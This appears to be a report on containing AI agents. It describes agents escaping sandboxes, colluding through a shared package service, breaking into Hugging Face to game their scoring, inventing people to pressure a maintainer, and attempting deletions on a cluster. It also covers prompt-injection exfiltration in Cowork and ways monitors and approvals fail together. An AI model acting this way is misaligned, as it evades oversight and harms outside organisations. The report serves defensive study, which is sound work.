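The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, released a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026. It measures whether agents can break out of containers. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, describe how it works:

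1. The researchers put a container inside a virtual machine, so that an agent that escapes from the container is still confined.
2. They give the container a known weakness and hide a secret text outside it.
3. They tell the agent to escape, but not what the weakness is.
4. The agent succeeds if it finds the secret text.

The 18 scenarios range from careless settings to kernel flaws that take many steps to exploit. An expert rated their difficulty from 1 to 5, based on how long a security professional would need.

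In the original tests, each model made five attempts at each scenario. The two best, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, escaped in about half their attempts. They did well at exploiting common configuration mistakes and succeeded 40% of the time at level 3, but never at level 4 or 5. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates that the hardest scenarios would take an experienced professional one to two hours.

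The success rate also rose with the computing budget, by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) doubled. Many attempts cost about $1, so an attacker who fails can easily try again. If an agent has a 40% chance of exploiting a particular weakness, and its attempts are independent, five attempts give it a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

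Within two months of publication, Marchand and colleagues had newer models to test, and one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, solved every scenario at least once, including the hardest ones, which had previously gone unsolved. It failed 14 times, a success rate of 84% if it made the full 90 attempts. In all 14 failures, the sandbox had stopped responding, which the researchers attribute to the agent's own attacks.

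The newer models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.5 million in the original tests, which probably explains part of the improvement. This shouldn't reassure firms much, because an attacker can also buy more tokens.

These results don't show that Mythos Preview can escape from containers in general. The researchers had put a weakness in every container, the agents had been told to escape, and nobody was watching for an attack. In ordinary use, a crashed sandbox might alert someone.

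AISI reported in March that every successful escape used a previously disclosed flaw. The scenarios were all built around known flaws, so the benchmark wasn't designed to show whether agents could find new ones. The result does show the value of installing security updates and checking settings, which would have closed the holes in these tests.

A model can also have a low escape rate because it stops early. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5, but it stopped early in 92% of its failed attempts. A different instruction might make it continue for longer.

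Marchand and colleagues advise developers not to rely on an ordinary container alone. They cite similar guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it. The benchmark excluded escapes through the hypervisor, so it doesn't test how well a virtual machine would contain an agent.

An agent that stays inside its sandbox can still learn things its operator meant to hide. In April 2026, AISI reported that the open-source agent OpenClaw had worked out from inside a sandbox which organisation was running it and who one of the human operators was, although AISI had taken steps to prevent this.

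### OpenAI's shared package service

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents showed they could also exploit previously unknown flaws. The company was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to exploit a software weakness and retrieve a secret text. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but it let them install software from a package service on its own network. Many sandboxes shared this service, which could reach the internet.

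OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the isolation failed:

1. Agents found that they could leave notes in the package service for other agents to read.
2. They exploited flaws in the service to make it contact the internet on their behalf.
3. They shared what they had learned, so agents that hadn't found a way out could use one that others had found.
4. Some used login details that people had accidentally published online, along with further security flaws, to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

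In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. A few that found the board refused to help with the attack.

Sharing through a message board made a rare escape much more dangerous. If one agent in 10,000 can find a way out and 20,000 agents try independently, there is an 86% chance that at least one will escape. Proper isolation between agents would limit the problem to one or a few of them, but hundreds more can follow if the agents can share what they find.

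Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for another way to get a passing score. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents quickly worked out how to produce the secret texts, but expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the software didn't check how the texts were obtained, so the attack gained them nothing.

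OpenAI ran the test to find out how dangerous its models were, but the harm fell largely on outsiders. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test but bore much of the risk. The agents also took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, though OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

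### Signs missed from May onward

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own account gives the main dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first note on the package service during training |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the service. At about this time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
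| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board. They decided not to stop it |
| 4–7 July | The service failed under heavy use. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and started a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
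| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to stop the test and connect it with the break-in |

OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in. It says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although other staff had already seen it. Part of the problem was therefore poor communication, which a stronger sandbox wouldn't have fixed.

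OpenAI had also left out many of its product safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. After the incident, it tested what some of those safeguards would have done. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and agent software from its products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

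These results suggest that the missing safeguards mattered, but they come from OpenAI and benefit from hindsight, because the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the alert on 27 June didn't stop the run.

The independent investigation has limits too. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied the period from 7 to 13 July, so they didn't examine the earlier warnings in detail. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though the researchers say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

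OpenAI has since removed the package service from the affected research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network control. It also now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

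In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls relying on stronger sandboxes alone a "losing battle", because agents will soon be more capable and may still try to cheat. This is a good argument for training agents to stop when a task is impossible, which OpenAI says it is doing. Sandboxes still need to be strong, because better behaviour isn't guaranteed either. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

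### Tests with an open internet connection

AISI had its own incident in the same month, but its agents didn't need to escape because they already had internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI gave them this access so they could download tools for a hacking challenge. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most came from one sustained effort, so the 19 actions weren't independent.

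In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, so that person's sandbox, rather than one around the agent, prevented harm.

The maintainer refused, whereas the testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. Maintainers expect bad code from strangers and have a reason to protect their own project. But one refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would catch bad code, and AISI admits that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented a worse result.

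Isolation can protect the organisation running an agent while leaving everyone else exposed. AISI's sandbox protected the institute, and the agents made no attempt to break out of it or attack the institute's other systems. But it did not protect people on the internet, because AISI had left the agents' internet access open.

Some task instructions were also faulty and made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and says it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

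AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI has tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and reconsidered how it designs them. AISI has resumed most of its testing, but some of the security work is unfinished.

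After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found a different mistake. It had told Claude that certain test environments had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models then broke into the systems of three real organisations, often treating them as part of the exercise. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

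Anthropic found these three incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs had an open internet connection, so we can't calculate the chance that an agent with such a connection will attack somebody. The first search also missed some runs with internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident from January 2026.

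Trying to connect to the internet from inside each environment before starting the agent could have revealed the mistake. Anthropic now plans closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside testing companies.

### An allowlist permits more than a destination

In Claude Cowork, files left the sandbox even though it worked as designed. An outside researcher reported the problem to Anthropic. Cowork has to communicate with Anthropic's servers, so its allowlist included their address. An attacker could hide instructions in a file in the user's shared folder, and Claude would follow them and upload other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network control let the files through because the address was on the allowlist.

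Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a list of places Claude could contact. It now thinks of each entry as granting a capability, because allowing an address also allows everything the agent can do there. A firm that allows an ordinary file-sharing website so that the agent can download a template might also let it upload the firm's invoices and send them to another user.

The three failures look quite similar from this point of view:

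| | Why the agent had access | What else the access allowed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork and Anthropic's servers | Cowork can't work without them | Uploading files to a stranger's account | Anthropic now lets through only requests that carry the session's own token |
| OpenAI's package service | Installing software | Leaving messages and, through flaws, reaching the internet | OpenAI removed the service and added separate network controls |
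| AISI's internet connection | Downloading tools | Contacting people and proposing changes to their software | AISI tightened access and added live monitoring |

Cowork's agents used a normal function of an approved service, while OpenAI's also exploited previously unknown flaws. A careful review of what each service could do might have revealed that agents could upload files or leave messages. It probably wouldn't have found the flaws, but it might have led OpenAI to ask why a service that untrusted agents could reach also had internet access.

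Permissions can be narrower than a list of allowed addresses. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, it can send finished code to GitHub only through a separate program. That program checks the destination, the repository and the branch (the version of the code being changed), then adds the user's login details, which never enter the sandbox. This takes more work than adding an address to a list, because someone has to decide which actions each task needs.

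### Which barriers held

Anthropic says the hypervisor and other widely used isolation software in its products have been dependable, and that the part that failed was the network control it built itself. This makes sense, because attackers and researchers have been testing the common components for years. But this is only one company's experience, and isolation software will also look dependable if nobody has seriously attacked it.

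OpenAI's agents did break through some of the barriers themselves. On 9 July, two of them separately took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. When one then tried to connect to the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it got out only through the package service. On 19 July, agents used a recently published flaw in the operating system to take control of an underlying machine, and went on to gain control of a research cluster. The flaws in SandboxEscapeBench were also already public.

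Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If an agent has a 1% chance of defeating each of two independent layers, it has a 0.01% chance of defeating both. If both layers trust the same package service, an agent that takes over that service may get past both at once, so its chance of defeating both could be close to 1%.

The finance firm has an easier problem than OpenAI because its invoice script doesn't need a network connection. The firm can first install the software the script needs, then disconnect the sandbox from the network and check that it is disconnected.

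The sandbox would hardly change the £9,000 loss in the invoice example, though, because it covers neither the email tool nor mistakes in the totals. It prevents damage that the example left out. Suppose one run in 1,000 would otherwise corrupt the firm's ledger, at a cost of £20,000. Preventing that would save £20,000 on average over 1,000 runs, more than twice the combined losses from exposed data and wrong totals.

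## When one safeguard depends on another or weakens it

A firm can run the invoice script in a sandbox, have an automated reviewer check each tool call, and ask the clerk to approve the email. The usual argument for combining safeguards is that one may catch what another misses. Suppose two safeguards miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful actions, and an action does harm only if it gets past both. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

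m₁ × m₂

Two safeguards that each miss 10% would then miss only 1% together. In practice, an action that is hard for one safeguard to recognise is often hard for the other too. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share for two safeguards that check the same input, where ρ is the correlation between their misses:

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

If ρ is 0.5, the two 10% safeguards miss 5.5% together. That is much worse than 1%, but still better than either safeguard alone.

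### Adding a person after the automated reviewer

In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 testers and an automated reviewer judged the same dangerous commands, so we can check whether their misses were independent. The reviewer allowed 116 of the commands. If the testers' misses were independent of the reviewer's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of those, or 13.6%. Anthropic reports that they stopped six. Chance alone would produce a number that low in fewer than one in 100 experiments.

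Complete overlap would have meant stopping none of the 116, so the result is closer to complete overlap than to independence. The correlation of about 0.09 understates the overlap, because the highest possible value is 0.14 when one side misses 11% and the other 86%.

The testers added so little mainly because they missed most of the dangerous commands, whether or not the reviewer caught them. The tendency of both checks to miss the same commands mattered less. If their misses had been independent, about 100 dangerous commands would have got past both checks instead of 110.

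The same counts show how much depends on who has the last word:

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands that run, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 910 |
| Reviewer alone | 116 |
| Both have to allow the command | 110 |
| Person can overrule the reviewer's block | 916 |

In the last arrangement, the 116 commands that the reviewer allows run without a prompt, and the person approves 800 of the 937 it blocks, so 916 run in total. Claude Code moves towards this arrangement when it goes back to asking the user after several blocks. But people would probably look harder at a command if they knew the reviewer had blocked it, so 916 is probably too high.

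The experiment doesn't settle whether adding a person is worthwhile, because the testers saw the dangerous command among routine prompts and weren't acting as a second check. Someone who knows a model has already approved a command may relax, but someone who sees only a few high-stakes requests may pay more attention. A person may also know something the reviewer doesn't, such as the auditor having left the accounting firm last week. The result is a reason not to ask people about everything the reviewer allows, but it is much weaker evidence against asking them about a few irreversible actions.

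### Which checks fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between automated checks on 560 agent actions that a good check should block. One check used 174 fixed rules to search the text of each action for dangerous patterns, and the others used language models to judge each action.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Predicted if independent | Missed by both |
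|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a Claude model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two Claude models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, because their misses overlapped about as much as those of models from the same company. Rules and models seem to fail for different reasons. A rule misses any command that its patterns don't cover, even one that a model would easily flag as dangerous.

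Combining checks that fail for different reasons isn't enough if one of them is weak. The rules missed 53% of 87 harmful actions from areas they weren't designed for, such as cloud systems. Improving one check may also add nothing to the combined protection. Extra rules cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth, but they stopped none of the harmful actions that a group of three models had let through. The test also didn't include attackers who adapted to the checks, and a real attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them.

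One of Yang's models often recommended human review instead of blocking an action. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if recommending review counts as a catch, and 9.8% if it doesn't. If the reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the actual miss rate would be about 8.7%. A company that tested only the model could therefore report a very low miss rate that depends on reviewers it hasn't tested.

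*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) studied a task similar to the invoice example. Twelve automated checkers, made from four small models, each checked a proposed payment against one of three sources: the supplier's invoice, the firm's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's website. When an attacker forged one source, the checkers that read it could be fooled into approving a fraud, but those reading the other two weren't. Much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, showed the same pattern. Using three excellent models instead of one therefore adds little protection if they all read the same forged invoice.

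This suggests counting sources instead of votes. A rule that required approval from checkers reading at least two different sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best voting rule blocked 7.4%. Both let through about 0.1% of frauds.

The two-source rule had a weakness too. One misleading note led ten of the twelve checkers to reject correct payments. The two that still approved them had both read the invoice. A forged invoice would have produced the same result, so no rule could have told the two cases apart. Adding ordinary software that compared the payment with the firm's supplier record solved this for the attacks tested, because the note doesn't affect that comparison. The payments were synthetic, and an attacker who forged two sources would still succeed.

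More layers of safeguards also block more harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around an older chat model. Based on separate measurements of each safeguard, the full set should have refused 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. These numbers won't carry over to today's agents, but they are a good reason to test safeguards in the combination a firm will use.

### When the user passes on the attack

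Layers can also fail together when an attacker deceives the user. This happened in Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, when Claude Code sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs.

Many defences against prompt injection check for a conflict between what the user wants and what the agent does. If a supplier's invoice contains an instruction to forward account numbers, that conflicts with the clerk's request for totals, and a reviewer can notice it. In the exercise, the harmful instruction was part of the employee's own request, so there was no such conflict. Anthropic points out that a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same.

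An approval prompt would probably not have helped much either, because it would have gone to the employee who had just accepted the task as routine. The reviewer and the approval prompt would both have depended on the judgement of one person, whom the attacker had already deceived. Multiplying their miss rates as if they were independent would have greatly overstated the protection.

Limits on file or network access would have stopped the theft because they don't depend on what the user wants, but only if they held even when the user agreed to lift them. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. When a sandboxed command first needs to reach a new internet address, the software normally prompts the user for approval, or sends the request to the automated reviewer in auto mode. That could return the decision to the deceived employee. A firm that wants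 protection from this kind of attack needs to set the permitted addresses centrally and prevent staff from adding to them.

The investigation created a further risk because Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt for discussion on Slack, which some of the company's agents read. After someone pointed this out, Anthropic added a marker to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

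### Exceptions that undo a sandbox

The miss rates of a sandbox and an approval prompt multiply only if a harmful command has to get past both. If approval lets the command run outside the sandbox, the command only has to get past the user. Suppose a sandbox lets 1% of harmful commands do damage, and the user misses 86.4% of harmful commands, as the testers did. About 0.9% do damage if both safeguards apply, compared with 86.4% if the user's approval removes the sandbox.

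Claude Code allows such exceptions because some legitimate tools don't work inside its sandbox:

1. A command fails in the sandbox.
2. Claude examines the failure and may ask to run the command again without the sandbox.
3. In manual mode, the user sees a prompt labelled "unsandboxed". In auto mode, the reviewer decides. In the mode that skips approvals, the command simply runs.

A user's standing rules can also approve the second attempt. If someone has allowed a type of command so that they aren't prompted each time, the same rule lets it run outside the sandbox without a prompt. The user may have thought the rule was safe because the sandbox was there. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing commands. Anthropic doesn't report how many of them also use the sandbox, so the number exposed to this problem is unknown.

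*ParseGap* (2026) found a similar fault in one version of Codex. Rules allowing certain commands also removed the sandbox, even when the user had chosen a read-only one. With the sandbox in place and no such rules, none of the 83 commands in two sets of tests made a lasting change to files. Rules the user had added to permit harmless inspection left them with less protection than having no rules.

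Claude Code has a strict setting that prevents Claude from retrying commands outside the sandbox. By default, the program runs commands without a sandbox if one isn't available, but a separate setting stops it from starting in that case. An administrator can enforce both settings. The firm then has to give tools that don't work in the sandbox narrow permissions in advance or do without them. Even in strict mode, the sandbox covers only commands, and Claude's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate rules.

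### Isolation and redaction can hide evidence

A virtual machine can protect a computer from an agent while making the agent harder to monitor. Many firms install endpoint security software, which checks each computer for signs of an attack. When Claude Cowork runs code in its virtual machine, that software detects only one running program and can't inspect what happens inside the virtual machine.

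This matters most for harm that the virtual machine permits. If an attacker gets the agent to damage files in the folder the user has shared, the virtual machine won't stop it, and the security software may not detect which command did it. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards to help investigate an attack, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring, which might interrupt the attack.

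The virtual machine may still be worth having, because it prevents damage that monitoring would only detect. A firm that uses one needs another way to monitor the agent, such as recording its tool calls outside the virtual machine and sending alerts while the agent works.

Redaction can similarly conflict with record-keeping. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises firms to record who started a task, what the agent did, which approvals it received and what changed, while minimising or redacting sensitive content. It says that prompts and other context can help explain an action but also create privacy obligations. An investigator who finds only the placeholder ACCOUNT_1 in the log may be unable to tell whether the agent paid the right supplier.

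The same could happen to an approver, though this is an inference rather than a documented failure. If the approval screen shows a placeholder instead of the supplier's account number, neither the clerk nor an automated reviewer with the same redacted data can notice that a fraudster has changed the number. The closest evidence is the study of four approval screens, where hiding part of the agent's record made a monitor miss more violations, though the study didn't use redaction to hide it.

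The software could hide the real number from the model but restore it on the screen of the clerk, who is already allowed to see supplier accounts. It could also compare the number with the firm's records and show whether they match. For investigations, the firm could keep the table of real values under separate access controls, although it would then have to protect that table for longer.

### Building layers that add protection

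Safeguards are most useful together when they have different information, fail for different reasons and can't switch each other off. In Chrome, Google uses a separate model to check an agent's actions and isolates it from untrusted content, so a malicious web page can't reach both models directly. As with auto mode, the disadvantage is that the checker can't take into account an important fact in a document it doesn't see. Ordinary software that tracks where data came from can fill some of that gap, as it did in the gate that cut unsafe effects to about 5%.

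*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) gives the rule that no later check may turn an earlier refusal into permission. It also compares two designs for a mode with fewer approval prompts. The first, used by the tested agent programs that have such a mode, removes the sandbox along with the prompts. The second removes the prompts but keeps the sandbox and the firm refusals. The second is safer because switching off the prompts doesn't give an attacker's instructions the user's full access.

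An action can pass several separate checks even though nobody authorised the agent to take it. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to expire and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are both within the permitted limits, but nobody has authorised the agent to sign a new contract. The firm needs to check whether renewal is part of the agent's task, which another check on the amount wouldn't show.

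Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for the whole arrangement. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes content from untrustworthy sources.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent. The invoice agent has all three, because it reads suppliers' files, sees their account numbers and sends email.

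The rule is useful because removing one property can block an attack that nobody has recognised. But it might not have prevented the report.csv case, because Meta also accepts limiting email to trusted recipients, and the auditor was one. It might not have prevented the phishing theft either, since a designer would normally treat an employee's own request as trustworthy. Where the rule falls back on human approval, it depends on how carefully the approver checks, and Meta warns that a user may confirm blindly. The rule is also not meant to prevent ordinary mistakes such as wrong totals.

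The firm could do better by splitting the invoice task. One session would read the invoices and calculate the totals, but couldn't send anything. A small program that the agent can't change would then accept only a table with the expected columns and numbers, and pass it to the email tool. The clerk could refuse the resulting email, but couldn't approve one the program had blocked.

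## What people and organisations do once a safeguard is in place

After a few months without a leak, the manager at the firm that split its invoice task might connect the agent to payroll, or the clerk might stop reading emails before approving them. Tests of the other safeguards wouldn't reveal either change, because those safeguards would still work as well as before.

### Seat belts and reckless driving

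Risk compensation means taking more risk because something offers protection. The best-known study of it is economist Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), which covers US rules from 1966 that required seat belts and other safety devices in cars. Peltzman compared the actual death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the rules.

In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls finding no benefit from car safety rules. Accidents had become less harmful but more frequent, and the number of drivers killed stayed about the same. His paper's most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate". He also found some evidence that pedestrians made up a larger share of the dead, so drivers may have shifted some of their risk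 to pedestrians.

Other economists mostly accept that drivers respond in this way, but they disagree about how much:

- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the direct benefit of the devices seemed to swamp it.
- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no extra risk-taking.
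- Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found enough to weaken the rules' effect noticeably, though their estimates were imprecise.

Peltzman now calls his original study "a primitive piece of work" and agrees that the dispute is about the size of the response. According to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, most tests found some offsetting but relied on aggregate data. Such data can't easily show whether the people who gained protection were the ones who drove less carefully.

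Studies of other safeguards also suggest that people usually offset only part of the protection by taking more risks. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of earlier analyses, concludes that the protection from helmets probably outweighs any change in how people cycle. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people stand closer to someone in a mask, but concludes that this offsets at most part of the mask's protection.

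A partial offset is therefore a reasonable first guess for AI agents too. The offset could be larger than for cars, though, because a reckless driver may die in a crash, while a manager who gives an agent access to too many files may lose nothing if it leaks them.

### How much extra risk cancels a safeguard

Let m be the number of harmful actions an agent would attempt without the safeguard, and L the average loss from each. The expected harm without the safeguard is m × L. Now add a safeguard with catch rate d, and suppose people respond by using the agent in ways that multiply the harmful attempts by g. The expected harm becomes

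g × m × (1 − d) × L

This equals the original harm when

g = 1 / (1 − d)

| Safeguard | Catch rate | Growth in harmful attempts that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.05 times |
| Approval, average for Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 1.16 times |
| Approval as first assumed in the invoice example | 80% | 5 times |
| Anthropic's automated reviewer | 89% | 9.1 times |

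A small increase in an agent's chances to do harm can cancel the benefit of a weak safeguard. If approval prompts reassure a firm enough that it gives its agent 16% more of these chances, the prompts do not reduce harm overall, and few firms would notice a change that small. It would take a much larger increase to cancel the benefit of the automated reviewer.

The calculation's most doubtful assumption, among several, is that the average loss stays the same. If the loss grows by a factor h, the safeguard's benefit disappears when g × h reaches 1/(1 − d). For example, if broader access makes the average loss five times as large, the automated reviewer's benefit disappears once harmful attempts reach only 1.8 times their original number.

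This can easily happen with approval, as the invoice example shows. A prompt that catches 13.6% of bad emails cuts the expected loss due to exposed data from £5,000 to £4,320. But if the prompt reassures the clerk enough to share the whole finance drive instead of picking out a folder, the average loss per leak might rise from £500 to £600. The expected loss would then be £5,184, more than without the prompt.

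The formula also assumes a constant catch rate, but people's catch rates fall as prompts accumulate, and the reviewer's could be lower on new, untested kinds of work.

The break-even growth factor of 9.1 applies to someone who previously had no safeguard. For someone who switches from manual approval to the reviewer, it is about 7.8, because manual approval was already stopping a few harmful actions.

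More attempts may also mean more useful work. If the firm reconciles nine times as many invoices, its total loss may return to its original level, but the safeguard has still cut the loss per invoice by 89%. Suppliers may still care more about the total, because the leaks harm them and they get little benefit from the extra work.

### Switching the safeguard off

Anthropic reports that, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without an approval prompt. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules almost as permissive, such as one allowing any Python program.

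It isn't clear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, almost everyone with a rule had a very broad one. In the second, about a quarter of all active users had a very broad rule. Anthropic adds that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Besides using rules, people can avoid permission prompts by turning off permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

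None of this shows risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected, as when a driver wearing a seat belt drives faster. These users are removing the safeguard, probably because the prompts annoy them. If they felt protected by the prompts, they would have a reason to keep them. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which people granted too many permissions when prompts overwhelmed them.

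Users react the same way to other safeguards. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that repeated prompts to rerun failed commands outside a sandbox push users to disable the sandbox entirely. In one of its cases, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Switching a safeguard off reduces its coverage, c, the share of harmful actions it can act on. If it catches a share d of those, its effective catch rate is c × d. If approval applies in only 75% of sessions, and harmful actions are equally common in the rest, a catch rate of 13.6% falls to 10.2%. An increase of only 11% in harmful attempts would then cancel the benefit.

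Some of the sessions without checks may be quite safe. Anthropic provides a ready-made container for running Claude Code unattended, and says that a tight perimeter "means you can relax oversight". Turning off prompts inside the container replaces one safeguard with another, which could be an improvement if the container's limits are narrow. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 25% of sessions ran in such a container.

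An automated reviewer can also be a better choice than a comparison with attentive human approval suggests, because it checks actions that might otherwise go unchecked. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode, which uses such a reviewer, because constant approval prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. The reviewer has blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May, though some of those blocks may have been mistakes.

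### Doing more with the safeguard on

Among Anthropic's Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This is consistent with compensation, because people who feel protected may give the agent more to do.

But Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison. If it compared adopters with everyone else, the busiest teams may have been the first to adopt. If it compared the same people before and after, newer models might account for some of the increase. More output may also just reflect less time waiting for someone to press "allow".

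An increase of this size would offset only a small part of the reviewer's benefit. If harmful attempts also rose by 25%, every 100 dangerous commands under manual approval would become 125 under auto mode. About 86 of the 100 would run, compared with about 14 of the 125. But the number of pull requests may be a poor measure of danger, because an agent that works unattended for hours may take many more actions per pull request.

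Anthropic's own use of Claude fits risk compensation better. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have "rejected out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. It says safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but the possible damage keeps growing as agents get more access.

This undermines the assumption that the loss per action stays the same, but it still doesn't prove that the safeguards caused the change. Agents have become much more useful, so Anthropic had a reason to extend their access anyway. Extending access was also a deliberate decision, unlike the unconscious change in driving that people usually mean by risk compensation.

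During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are groups of programs running on a computing cluster, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs using hundreds of processors. Auto mode stopped it, but Claude could only try this because it had access to the cluster.

Being able to undo mistakes may also encourage risk-taking. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) compares this to moral hazard, the tendency to be less careful when someone else covers the loss. If software quietly reverses an agent's errors, a developer can let the agent guess and fail more often. The developer gets a faster product, while others pay for the computing and bear any wider disruption. The paper suggests lowering an agent's reputation score each time its action has to be undone, much as aviation records near misses even when nobody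 is hurt. The paper offers no measurements, so the effect could be small.

In the experiment on standing rules, the nearest thing to direct evidence, people who had written rules approved more of the overreach they were asked about than people who hadn't. The researcher assigned most participants at random, so writing the rules probably made people more permissive. But they supervised a simulated assistant for one session, and nobody knows whether people behave the same way with their own money and email over several months.

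Anthropic could test whether auto mode changes how much access teams grant by switching it on for different teams at random dates and recording how much each team grants before and after.

### Who takes the blame for an approved action

An approval prompt changes who seems responsible, even when it doesn't change the outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

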